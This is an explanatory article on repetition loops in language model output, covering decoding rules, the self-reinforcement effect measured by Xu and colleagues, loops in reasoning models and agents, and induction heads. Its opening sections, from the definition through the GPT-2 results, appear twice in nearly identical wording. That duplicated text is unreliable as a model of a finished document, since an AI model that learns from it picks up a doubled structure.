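# Self-reinforcing repetition loops in language model generation

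## What a repetition loop is

A repetition loop is a stretch of language model output in which the same phrase, sentence or step recurs without progress. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting how a text continues. Sometimes it repeats a phrase once, then produces almost nothing but that phrase until it reaches its length limit.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give a typical example of a repetition loop in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on Wikipedia articles, then gave it the opening of a passage about a crater on the Moon. The model continued sensibly at first, giving an age and a location for the crater. Then it wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence until the end of the printed sample. The sentence is grammatical,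 and something like it might well appear once in an encyclopedia, but people hardly ever repeat a sentence this way. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, the rate of immediate whole-sentence repeats is 0.02%.

### How a model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, taken from a fixed vocabulary. The context is all the text the model can see when it predicts the next token, including whatever it has itself written so far. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one of them, and the program adds that token to the context before the next step begins. This is autoregressive generation. In symbols, the model assigns a text of tokens x₁ … xₙ the probability

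p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where each factor depends on everything that came before it.

So the model's own output affects its later predictions just as the user's prompt does. A sentence produced by a slightly unlucky choice becomes part of the evidence about what kind of text this is. No separate step checks whether the text has started repeating itself.

Earlier text influences the prediction mostly through attention. At each position, attention assigns weights to the earlier positions and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, so one head may draw on the previous token while another draws on an occurrence of the same word a page earlier.

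The decoding rule strongly affects loops. Suppose a model has just written "on the southern edge of the northern" and gives "highlands" a probability of 0.6, "plains" 0.3 and "rim" 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it writes "highlands". Plain sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so it writes "rim" about one time in ten.

Temperature changes the probabilities before the program samples a word. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature t, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the three words have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2, about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

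Truncation sampling discards the unlikely tokens and draws from the rest. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.8, that set is "highlands" and "plains", whose probabilities rescale to two thirds and one third, and "rim" can no longer occur. A newer rule, min-p, keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

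*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, which cuts off unlikely tokens. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely in a given place but together come up often enough to derail a text. Cutting them off can also leave only one token to choose from. If the probability of "highlands" rises to 0.95 and p is 0.9, top-p keeps only "highlands", so that step is the same as greedy decoding.

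### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

The same work by Holtzman and colleagues began the study of loops as a feedback process. They had GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 762-million-parameter model, continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages were stuck, compared with 0.28% of the human-written ones. Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable, reduced the rate to 28.94%, still about a hundred times the human rate. Sampling from the full distribution reduced it to 0.22%, but the text was often gibberish. Top-p sampling at 0.95 gave 0.36% and kept the text readable. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7, a common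 setting at the time, gave 8.86%.

They also repeated a phrase in the context and found that the model gave it a higher probability with each repetition. They described this as a positive feedback loop and found it for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, long or short, including phrases sampled at random. Xu and colleagues later measured the rise in detail and called it the self-reinforcement effect.

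To explain why the most probable text is so bad, Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing repeatedly departs from the most predictable wording, while a model that scores one word at a time is pushed towards it. They doubted that larger models trained on the same objective would solve the problem.

GPT-2 Large is tiny by present standards and was not trained to follow instructions, and loops became rarer in later models. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and looping in the output, and greatly reduced the looping by dropping out attention to repeated words during training. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, connect the decline with larger models and better instruction data (examples of requests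 with good answers, used in later training), and several of the instruction-trained models they tested hardly looped. The decline does not refute the earlier doubt, because scale and training data changed together.

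## What a repetition loop is

A repetition loop is a stretch of language model output in which the same phrase, sentence or step recurs without progress. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting how a text continues. Sometimes it repeats a phrase and then produces almost nothing else until it reaches its length limit.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes a typical repetition loop. The researchers trained a model with 750 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on Wikipedia articles, then gave it the opening of a passage about a crater on the Moon. The model continued sensibly at first, giving the crater's age and a position near the lunar south pole. Then it wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence to the end of the printed sample. The sentence is grammatical, and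 something like it might well appear once in an encyclopedia. But people hardly ever repeat sentences this way. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, immediate repeats of a whole sentence come to 0.02%.

### How a model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, taken from a fixed vocabulary. The context is all the text the model can see when it predicts the next token, including whatever it has itself written so far. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one of them, and the program adds that token to the context before the next step begins. This is autoregressive generation. In symbols, the model assigns a text of tokens x₁ … xₙ the probability

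p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where each factor depends on everything that came before it.

So the model's own output affects its later predictions just as the user's prompt does. A sentence produced by a slightly unlucky choice becomes part of the evidence about what kind of text this is. No separate step checks whether the last paragraph has become repetitive.

Earlier text influences the prediction mostly through attention. At each position, attention assigns weights to the earlier positions and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, so one head may draw on the previous token while another draws on where the same word appeared a page earlier.

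Loops depend heavily on the decoding rule. Suppose a model has just written "on the southern edge of the northern" and gives "highlands" a probability of 0.6, "plains" 0.3 and "rim" 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "highlands". Plain sampling draws a token according to these probabilities, so it writes "rim" one time in ten on average.

Temperature changes the probabilities before the program samples a word. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature t, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the three words have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they have probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

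Truncation sampling discards the unlikely tokens and draws from the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8, that set is "highlands" and "plains". Their probabilities rescale to two thirds and one third, and "rim" can no longer occur. Min-p, a newer rule, keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

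*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling to cut off the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely in a given place but together come up often enough to derail a text. The cutoff can also remove every alternative to the most likely token. If the probability of "highlands" rises to 0.95 and p is 0.9, top-p keeps only "highlands", so that step is the same as greedy decoding.

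### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

The study of loops as a feedback process starts with the same work by Holtzman and colleagues. They had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter OpenAI model, continue the openings of web documents in passages of up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages got stuck, compared with 0.28% of the human-written ones. Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable, lowered the rate to 28.94%, still about a hundred times the human rate. Sampling from the full distribution lowered it to 0.22%, but the text was often gibberish. Top-p sampling at 0.95 produced far more coherent text, with a rate of 0.36%. Sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting at the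 time, gave a rate of 8.86%.

They also repeated a phrase in the context and measured the probability the model gave it the next time. The probability rose with each repetition. They described this as a positive feedback loop and found it for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, long or short, including phrases sampled at random. Xu and colleagues later measured the rise in detail and called it the self-reinforcement effect.

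Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the most probable text is bad because people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing repeatedly departs from the most predictable wording. They also conjectured that a model that scores one word at a time has trouble capturing this, and they doubted that larger models trained on the same objective would solve the problem.

These results are dated, because GPT-2 Large is tiny by present standards and was not trained to follow instructions. Loops became rarer in later models. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and looping in the output, and greatly reduced the looping by dropping out attention to repeated words in the training data. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, connect the decline with larger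 models and better instruction data (examples of requests with good answers), and several of the instruction-trained models they tested looped very little. The decline does not refute the earlier doubt about size, because size and training data changed together.

Loops returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Their training examples contain many backward steps, such as restating the problem or starting over, and Pipis and colleagues think these make loops more likely. Every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Researchers still disagree on whether the cause lies mainly in the training text or in the trained network, and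 *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes the dispute.

Models also still fall into the older, simpler kind of loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, report that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can repeat a line until their token budget runs out. The rate depends heavily on what the user asks for. At default settings, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, never looped on prompts for prose but looped on 21% of prompts for structured output. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% and 16%, respectively. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, found fewer loops in models of 70 and 120 billion parameters than in small ones, but did not find that size eliminated them. However, they ran the large models in a compressed form that tends to make repetition worse. Closed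 commercial models do better still. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, report that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, looped in roughly 5% to 7% of cases on tasks built to provoke loops.

### Loops of words, of meaning and of action

The South Crater output is a verbatim loop, in which the model copies a span from its context token for token. Verbatim loops are easy to detect with a short program. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times.

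In a loop of meaning, the model repeats the same reasoning step in different words, so a program that looks only for long runs of copied text can miss it. Pipis and colleagues print a trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, working on a competition problem: how many eight-digit numbers using each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22? The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must sum to 18, as must those in the even positions. It then set the last digit aside but didn't subtract it from the even positions' total. That forced the last digit to be zero, which the problem rules out. The model noted the contradiction, went back to the divisibility rule, derived 18 again, and made the same mistake, repeating this cycle about five more times.

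A loop that repeats an idea in different words can also turn into one that repeats the same words. On another problem from the same competition, about sorting letters into two-letter words, the same model kept re-deriving in new wording that each word is its pair of letters in alphabetical order. It escaped the loop for a while, then fell back into it and ended up repeating nearly the same sentence endlessly. Duan and colleagues describe this order as typical of the reasoning loops they studied, with sentences that differ in wording but mean much the same recurring in a cycle before exact repetition begins. If this order holds generally, exact repetition is a late stage of the loop.

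A language model can also repeat actions when it runs as an agent, meaning that it acts, sees the result and acts again, with the record kept in its context. The actions are typically tool calls, such as running a search or a command or clicking on a web page. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the cycle as reasoning, calling tools, observing the results and updating the state, until the agent finishes the task or hits a limit on turns, time or money. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "step loop" in such a system as a consecutive group of steps that repeats the same action or intent without moving the task forward. Its test for a repeat compares each step's purpose, action and tool output, so a loop still counts as one even if the agent rewords its accompanying thoughts. Loops can also involve more than one party. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to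 email, Discord chat and a file system, found that they could get into circular conversations that used up resources.

Identical tool calls in an agent's log are not enough to establish that the repetition is reinforcing itself. In plain text generation, the model's own output is its only new input, so feedback through the context is the first cause to suspect in a verbatim loop. An agent also receives tool results and runs inside ordinary software. If a tool returns the same error each time and the program retries on errors without a limit, the loop will be endless even if the model has no tendency to copy its own output. *When Agents Do Not Stop* attributes the danger to this surrounding software, specifically to feedback paths that no effective limit covers.

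### When repetition is useful

Most repetition is harmless, and a lot of it is necessary. A biography has to repeat its subject's name, a program has to spell a function's name the same way every time, and a song repeats its refrain. Xu and colleagues argue that a model should raise the probability of such words once they have occurred, so that an unusual surname, for example, becomes more likely after it first appears. This tendency to copy from the context is part of writing correctly, but in the South Crater loop it is excessive.

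One of the remedies for repetition that Weidmann and colleagues tested was a hard block on any sequence of tokens that had already occurred. It nearly eliminated exact repeats, but it also caused double-digit drops in Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics.

Repetition that looks like a malfunction can still contribute to a model's reasoning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares a base model with a version fine-tuned to reason in a language with little training text. A repetition penalty suppressed the loops in both models. Performance fell by 0.4 percentage points in the base model, which is within the noise, and by 9.7 points in the fine-tuned one. The study concludes that the base model looped when it had no further content to generate, whereas the fine-tuned model's repeated spans were "load-bearing"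 parts of its argument. This is only one comparison, but the difference is large.

Counting repeats can't settle whether a text is looping, and published loop rates depend heavily on the threshold used. Pipis and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, looped in 4% of its responses under the strict rule of 30 tokens and 20 appearances, but in 49% when they relaxed the rule to 10 tokens and 10 appearances. They read responses that only the looser rule had caught, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression. Longer texts also have more room for repeats. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* tried three measures of looping and found that all of them largely tracked length, so they could not support an apparent finding that fine-tuning had cut loops by a factor of 29. Deciding whether a text repeats "without progress", as the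 definition of a loop requires, therefore takes some judgment about what the text was for.

Nothing rewarded the model for repeating the South Crater sentence, but each copy made the next one more likely. Some psychologists describe habit in animals and people similarly, as a tendency to act that grows with repetition whether or not the action is rewarded. Is a repetition loop a habit of this kind? An agent's context also contains a record of its past actions. Could the same feedback make an agent keep doing something because it did it before, even after the reasons for doing it are gone?

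## How repetition raises the probability of more repetition

Loop counts measure how often a model gets stuck, but not how the probability of a phrase changes as the loop forms. To measure that change, Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed the whole text to the model, and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. The model didn't have to generate anything, because it computes probabilities for the next token at every position in a text, and the researchers could look up the value for the token that actually came next.

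After the words "I love", a model gives "oranges" some probability, presumably a low one, since people love many things. After "I love oranges. I love", it gives "oranges" a different probability. This second value is a copy probability, meaning the probability of the token that followed the same words earlier in the context. Both prompts end in "I love", so the difference between the two values is the effect of the earlier "I love oranges." Adding more copies of the sentence gives a curve of copy probability against the number of repetitions.

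### Three measures

Call the first occurrence of the sentence copy 0, the next one copy 1, and so on. Suppose the sentence has L tokens, and let pₙ(l) be the probability of its l-th token in copy n, given everything before it. Xu and colleagues computed three quantities for each copy:

- Average token probability: TPₙ = (1/L) · Σₗ pₙ(l)
- Rate of increased probability: IPₙ = (1/L) · (number of tokens for which pₙ(l) > p₀(l))
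- Winner rate: WRₙ = (1/L) · (number of tokens for which pₙ(l) > p₀(l) and the token is also the most probable one in the whole vocabulary at that step)

They then averaged each quantity over many sentences. Some invented numbers for "I love oranges." show how the three differ:

| Token | Probability in copy 0 | Probability in copy 1 | Higher than in copy 0? | Most probable token in copy 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
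| I | 0.05 | 0.04 | no | no |
| love | 0.10 | 0.54 | yes | yes |
| oranges | 0.05 | 0.32 | yes | no ("you" has 0.40) |
| . | 0.60 | 0.90 | yes | yes |

The average token probability rises from 0.20 to 0.45. Three of the four tokens become more probable, so the rate of increased probability is 0.75. Only "love" and the full stop are winners, so the winner rate is 0.5.

The winner rate matters most for greedy decoding. With these numbers, greedy decoding would write "you" after "I love", so the sentence would not repeat. Once the winner rate reaches 1, greedy decoding copies the whole sentence.

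For sampling, the average token probability is more informative, but it can overstate how likely a loop is to continue. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the chance of sampling the whole sentence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 90%. Small differences in token probability near 1 therefore make a large difference to how long a sampled loop lasts.

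### The rise and its ceiling

Xu and colleagues ran the test on the same 750-million-parameter model that produced the South Crater loop. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles kept out of training, 1,000 from a collection of books, and 1,000 made of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

After a sentence had appeared once, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable, whichever source the sentences came from. All three measures kept rising with the number of copies and then levelled off. Individual tokens followed almost the same pattern. The probability rose almost without interruption and then stabilised both for "general" in "She is named a proxy general under Gaara" and for "rounds" in a random string that begins "fría backed rounds Manganiello".

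These curves also rule out a simple explanation of loops. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier theoretical analysis that approximated language models as first-order Markov models, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Such a model can loop, but the probability of "oranges" after "love" would be the same in the hundredth copy as in the first, so the curve would be flat.

Repetition raised a sentence's probability faster when that probability was higher to begin with. The Wikipedia and book sentences levelled off at a high probability after a few repetitions, while the random strings climbed more slowly and levelled off lower. To check this within a single source, Xu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial probability, and the groups that started higher also ended higher. They call this a stronger self-reinforcement effect, meaning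 that the probability rises faster and reaches a higher level. The total increase is not necessarily larger, since a random string starts near zero and has the most room to rise.

A model trained to repeat itself less can still become more likely to repeat a sentence as copies of it accumulate. One earlier training method, which raises the probability of words the text has not yet used, reduced the share of duplicated four-word sequences in the model's greedy output from 44% to 23%. But when Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to the model trained this way, the probabilities still rose with almost every copy. Only their method, DITTO, which trains the model on artificial repetitions, made the probabilities fall.

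### Reinforcement from fragments

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement on two families of much larger models from Meta. They tested OPT in seven sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and LLaMA in four, from 7 to 65 billion. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. Across 1,000 sentences from each of the same three kinds of source, ten repetitions raised the average probability considerably in every model. The two studies share authors, so this is not an independent replication, but it shows that the effect is not limited to one small model trained on Wikipedia.

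The two studies differ on random strings. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, the probability of even random strings rose from near zero to near 1. They suggest that model size and the amount of training text may explain the difference, and compare their largest model, at 65 billion parameters, with one of 150 million, though Xu and colleagues give their model's size as 750 million. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the OPT family includes models smaller than Xu's, and Yan and colleagues report a strong effect at every size. The amount of training text also differed, from hundreds of millions of tokens in the earlier study to as many as trillions in the later one. The weak effect on random strings may therefore be specific to Xu's model. The finding that one earlier occurrence is enough to raise most probabilities looks more robust.

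Yan and colleagues then tested how much of a sentence has to recur. They kept some tokens fixed and replaced the rest with new random ones in every copy, which they illustrate with the series "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". They found reinforcement even when the copies had only one token in common. With two tokens in common, the first cued the second, which became more probable each time the pair recurred. Keeping four tokens strengthened the effect further.

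In LLaMA models given random strings, the probability of a token that always came directly after its partner rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. It rose only to about 0.2 when other tokens came between the two, and the number of those tokens made little difference. The probability also depended on the kind of text. With four tokens kept, it reached about 0.8 in sentences from books but only about 0.5 in sentences from Wikipedia. Yan and colleagues found the same kind of reinforcement in LLaMA-2, Mistral and GPT-J, though its strength varied.

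Repeating part of a sentence, such as its opening or a fixed label, is enough to make whatever usually follows that part more likely, even when the surrounding words are new.

Reinforcement also grew with model size, especially between tokens that were not adjacent, even though larger models generally loop less. The two facts are compatible because the test supplies the repetitions, so it measures how strongly a model continues an existing pattern, not how often it would start one. A larger model could be better at picking up patterns from its context and still be less likely to start repeating sentences.

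Models also learn tasks by picking up patterns from a few worked examples in their context, which is called in-context learning. If every example ends in "Answer:" and one of the letters A to D, the model learns to reply with only a letter. Yan and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. When they hid the questions and the text of the options in the examples, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA still put its probability on the four letters. When they replaced the option letters and the word "Answer:" with equivalents such as "I." and "Reply", that probability fell sharply.

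The same reinforcement can mislead a model. Yan and colleagues rearranged the options in each example so that the correct answer, the letter after "Answer:", was always D. With five of these examples, the model correctly answered 77% of the questions whose answer was D, compared with 60% when the answers in the examples were balanced. Its accuracy on the other questions fell from 64% to 58%. The repeated letter shifted the model's choices but did not override the content of the questions, since the model still answered most of the other questions correctly.

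### Newer models and a limit on the effect

There are fewer measurements of this kind on recent models. The test requires the model's probability for every token of a supplied text, which researchers can compute for open-weight models but usually can't get from commercial ones. Chen and Wang's loop counts for recent models don't include a curve of probability against repetitions. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which deals with models made smaller by removing parameters, includes such a curve for one repeated sentence, "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place". The token probabilities quickly approach their maximum. The curve has the same shape as in 2022, but one sentence is weak evidence.

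*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) provides broader evidence, on open models mostly from 2024 and 2025. Wang repeated a single noun up to 30 times, then measured its probability at one of two places. At the first, directly after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off by about 20. Wang checked this on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and on ModernBERT, which fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right.

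After the block of copies, Wang also added the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", and measured the probability that the repeated noun came next. This probability typically rose at first and then fell as the number of copies grew. In Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 0.22 after three copies and had fallen to 0.07 after thirty.

Wang reports a drop in all 13 models tested, but that count is weaker evidence than it seems. The drop for each word is the difference between its highest probability and its probability after 30 copies, as a share of the highest. The drop can never be negative, because the 30-copy value is included when finding the highest. The averaged curves are better evidence, because they could have kept rising. They turned downward before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models, although in some of them only slightly. In OLMo-2-1B, for example, the probability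 fell from 0.039 to 0.033.

Thirty copies of the noun made it less likely than a few copies did, but still far more likely than no copies. In the four models that Wang examined more closely, the noun had a probability of 0.04 to 0.26 after 30 copies, and a probability below 0.001 when the block was missing or consisted of a different repeated word.

Wang's results and those of Yan and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on a cue recurring. In a repetition loop, the words just before each prediction match the words before the same token in earlier copies. The new sentence in Wang's test breaks that match, so the words just before the noun no longer cue it. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for an older finding that models given repetitive text could recover and write well. The researchers in that earlier study drew tokens at random. Once a randomly drawn token changes the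 sentence, the words before the next token no longer match the earlier copies, and the model's tendency to copy weakens.

### An inserted word in speech models

All these tests measured the probabilities that models assigned to a fixed text. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) instead measured what models generated. A full-duplex speech model listens and talks at the same time, producing tokens continuously even while the other person is speaking.

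Kim and colleagues played recordings of human conversations to several such models for up to an hour. Two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, keep only about the last four minutes in their context. Moshi fell into repetition in 65% of its 40 runs, and PersonaPlex in 90%. In one conversation, the model was fluent at the start but by the sixth minute was repeating "you go back to your normal life". The most repeated words during these episodes were short and common, such as "of", "then", "you" and "yeah". In PersonaPlex, the word that dominated an episode had usually become more frequent before the episode started.

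That pattern fits self-reinforcement, but something else could have caused both the early rise and the later loop. So the researchers inserted a word they chose themselves. They took 20 conversations per model that later ended in repetition and went back to a point at least 30 seconds before the repetition began. There they made the model say "purple", a word that had not occurred in the previous two minutes, between 0 and 32 times. Then they let the model speak freely for 20 seconds and counted how often it said "purple", excluding the forced occurrences. They ran each version three times with different random draws.

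Without an insertion, neither model ever said "purple". In PersonaPlex, the word's share of the model's speech rose steeply over the first four insertions and kept growing, reaching 28.4% after 32. In Moshi, the share also tended to rise but stayed below 10%. Since only the number of insertions varied, this is good evidence that repetition in the context causes more repetition in speech. The size of the effect may not be typical, though, because the model was already heading for a loop in every conversation.

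Kim and colleagues also tried to prevent the loops. In Moshi, a penalty on recently used words kept all 40 runs free of repetition, compared with 35% of runs without it. But such a penalty would reduce repetition whatever its cause, so this result is little evidence of self-reinforcement. They also tested a change that doesn't penalize repeated words. As a conversation goes on, Moshi's context drops its oldest entries, including the first one, which was always present in the training setup that the researchers could inspect. Keeping that one entry left 90% of runs free of repetition. Much of Moshi's repetition therefore seems to depend on a separate fault in how it handles long conversations, which would fit its weaker response to "purple". Self-reinforcement can still keep a loop going when something else helped start it.

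### Who wrote the repeated text

In each of these experiments, the researchers chose what to repeat, so the effect does not require the model to have written the text. Xu and colleagues repeated sentences by hand because a model doesn't always loop on its own, and when it does, the copies often differ slightly, which makes token-by-token comparison impossible. They also wanted to know whether the effect occurs in language modelling in general or only with sentences the model had produced. For comparison, they tracked the word "located" through the South Crater loop, which the model had written on its own, and found that the word's probability rose in the same way.

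This is unsurprising, since the same tokens in the context give the same probabilities regardless of who wrote them. The context can show who wrote what, for example through the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies in a chat, and in the speech experiment "purple" entered the context as the model's own speech. But Xu and colleagues found the effect in plain text with no signs of authorship, so it differs from a habit that an animal forms by acting.

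Whether a model or a person wrote the text still affects which sentences end up in the context. Sentences that a model writes by greedy decoding tend to start with a high probability, and in Xu and colleagues' test, the probability of such sentences rose fastest with repetition.

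## What happens inside the network during a loop

Each copy of a phrase in the context makes the next copy more probable, so some part of the network must match the current words to the earlier ones. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. Attention heads first add information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network, whose units are called neurons, processes each position separately. The model computes its scores for the next token from the last layer's vector.

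Some researchers record which attention heads or neurons become active during a loop. This evidence is only correlational, because a neuron can be active during repetition without causing it. To test for causation, other researchers switch off or boost parts of the network and have the model generate text again. They also need to change randomly chosen parts in the same way for comparison, because any damage to a network can change how often it loops.

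### The copying circuit

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues identified such heads in 2021, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that they are important.

Suppose the context contains A B … A, where A is "South" and B is "Crater". The model has reached the second "South" and has to predict the next token.

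1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Crater", it adds to the vector a record that the preceding token was "South".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "South", with these records. The record at "Crater" matches.
3. The induction head puts a high attention weight on "Crater", reads which token stands there, and raises the score of "Crater" as the next token.

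This circuit doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works on random tokens, and researchers use that to find induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers feed the model a random sequence twice in a row. During the second copy, they measure how much attention each head puts on the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

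More copies can strengthen the push because their attention weights add up. A head computes a score sᵢ for how well position i matches, and the attention weight on that position is

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

so the weights sum to one. Suppose exp(s) is 50 at every "Crater" that follows a "South", and 1 at each of 200 other positions. With one copy, "Crater" gets 50/250, or 0.2, of the head's attention. With two copies it gets 0.33, with four 0.5, and with sixteen 0.8. If each copy is a ten-token sentence, it also adds nine tokens that don't match, and the share can never exceed 50/59, or about 0.85.

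These invented numbers give a curve that is steep at first and then flat, like the measured ones, but real loops may not grow this way. If a head already puts 99% of its attention on the first copy, a second copy adds almost nothing, and the rise must come from elsewhere in the network.

Olsson and colleagues' evidence was about learning from context in general, not about loops. They studied small models with one to three layers and no feed-forward networks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* recounts that induction heads appeared during training just as the models became better at using their context, which the researchers measured by comparing predictions of the 500th token with predictions of the 50th. This is a correlation, but the models also lost some of this ability when the researchers removed the heads, which is causal evidence that the heads contribute to it.

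### Switching off induction heads

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested the link between induction heads and repetition loops, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 100 texts that had become repetitive under greedy decoding, went back to the point where the repetition began, and let the model continue with some of its attention heads switched off. Switching off the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores, 31 out of 1,024, sharply reduced the repetition.

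Induction heads help cause loops, but other heads seem to contribute too. Removing random heads also reduced repetition to some extent, and removing more than 3% of the induction heads brought some of the repetition back. Doan and colleagues take this rebound as a sign that only a small subset of heads is responsible, but it could also mean that a badly damaged model loops for other reasons. In another of their tests, removing induction heads made the model produce broken output.

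Without the top 3% of its induction heads, the model looped less but lost most of its ability to pick up a pattern from examples. Doan and colleagues showed it ten labelled examples, such as strings that did or did not follow the pattern in XHXH, and asked it to label one more. Without those heads, the share of patterned examples that it labelled correctly fell by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the pattern.

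The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory of looping called "induction head toxicity". In this theory, induction heads come to dominate the model's scores and suppress the contributions of other heads, until almost all the probability falls on the copied token.

### Two routes into the same loop

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested whether the same attention heads are involved whenever a model repeats the same words, as would be expected if one circuit produced every loop. They used Pythia, a family of open models, mainly the version with 1.4 billion parameters.

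To collect natural repetition, Mahaut and Franzon cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and let the model continue each one with greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations fell into a cycle, and they kept the prompts that had led to one. They then induced repetition by taking the repeated passage from each natural loop and placing two copies of it in an otherwise empty context. The model continued copying every time. It wrote the same words in both conditions, such as a sentence about ruthenium complexes being better catalysts than iridium complexes.

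In natural loops, the model assigned the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycles, but in induced loops the probability started much lower and rose steeply over the first few cycles. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. Mahaut and Franzon already knew that the natural prompts would lead to loops, whereas the induced condition started from a single copy of the passage, without the text that had originally led up to it.

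Mahaut and Franzon also trained a mapping from each head's output to the vocabulary to estimate how strongly the head pushed towards the token that would continue the cycle, relative to the most likely token that would break it. One head in layer 4 and one in layer 9 pushed towards repetition in both natural and induced loops. A head in layer 8 pushed towards repetition in natural loops but against it in induced ones, and a head in layer 10 was strongly active only in induced loops. Among the remaining heads, many pushed weakly towards repetition in natural loops, and none pushed much against it. In induced loops, most were close to neutral, and a few pushed against repetition, more strongly with each cycle.

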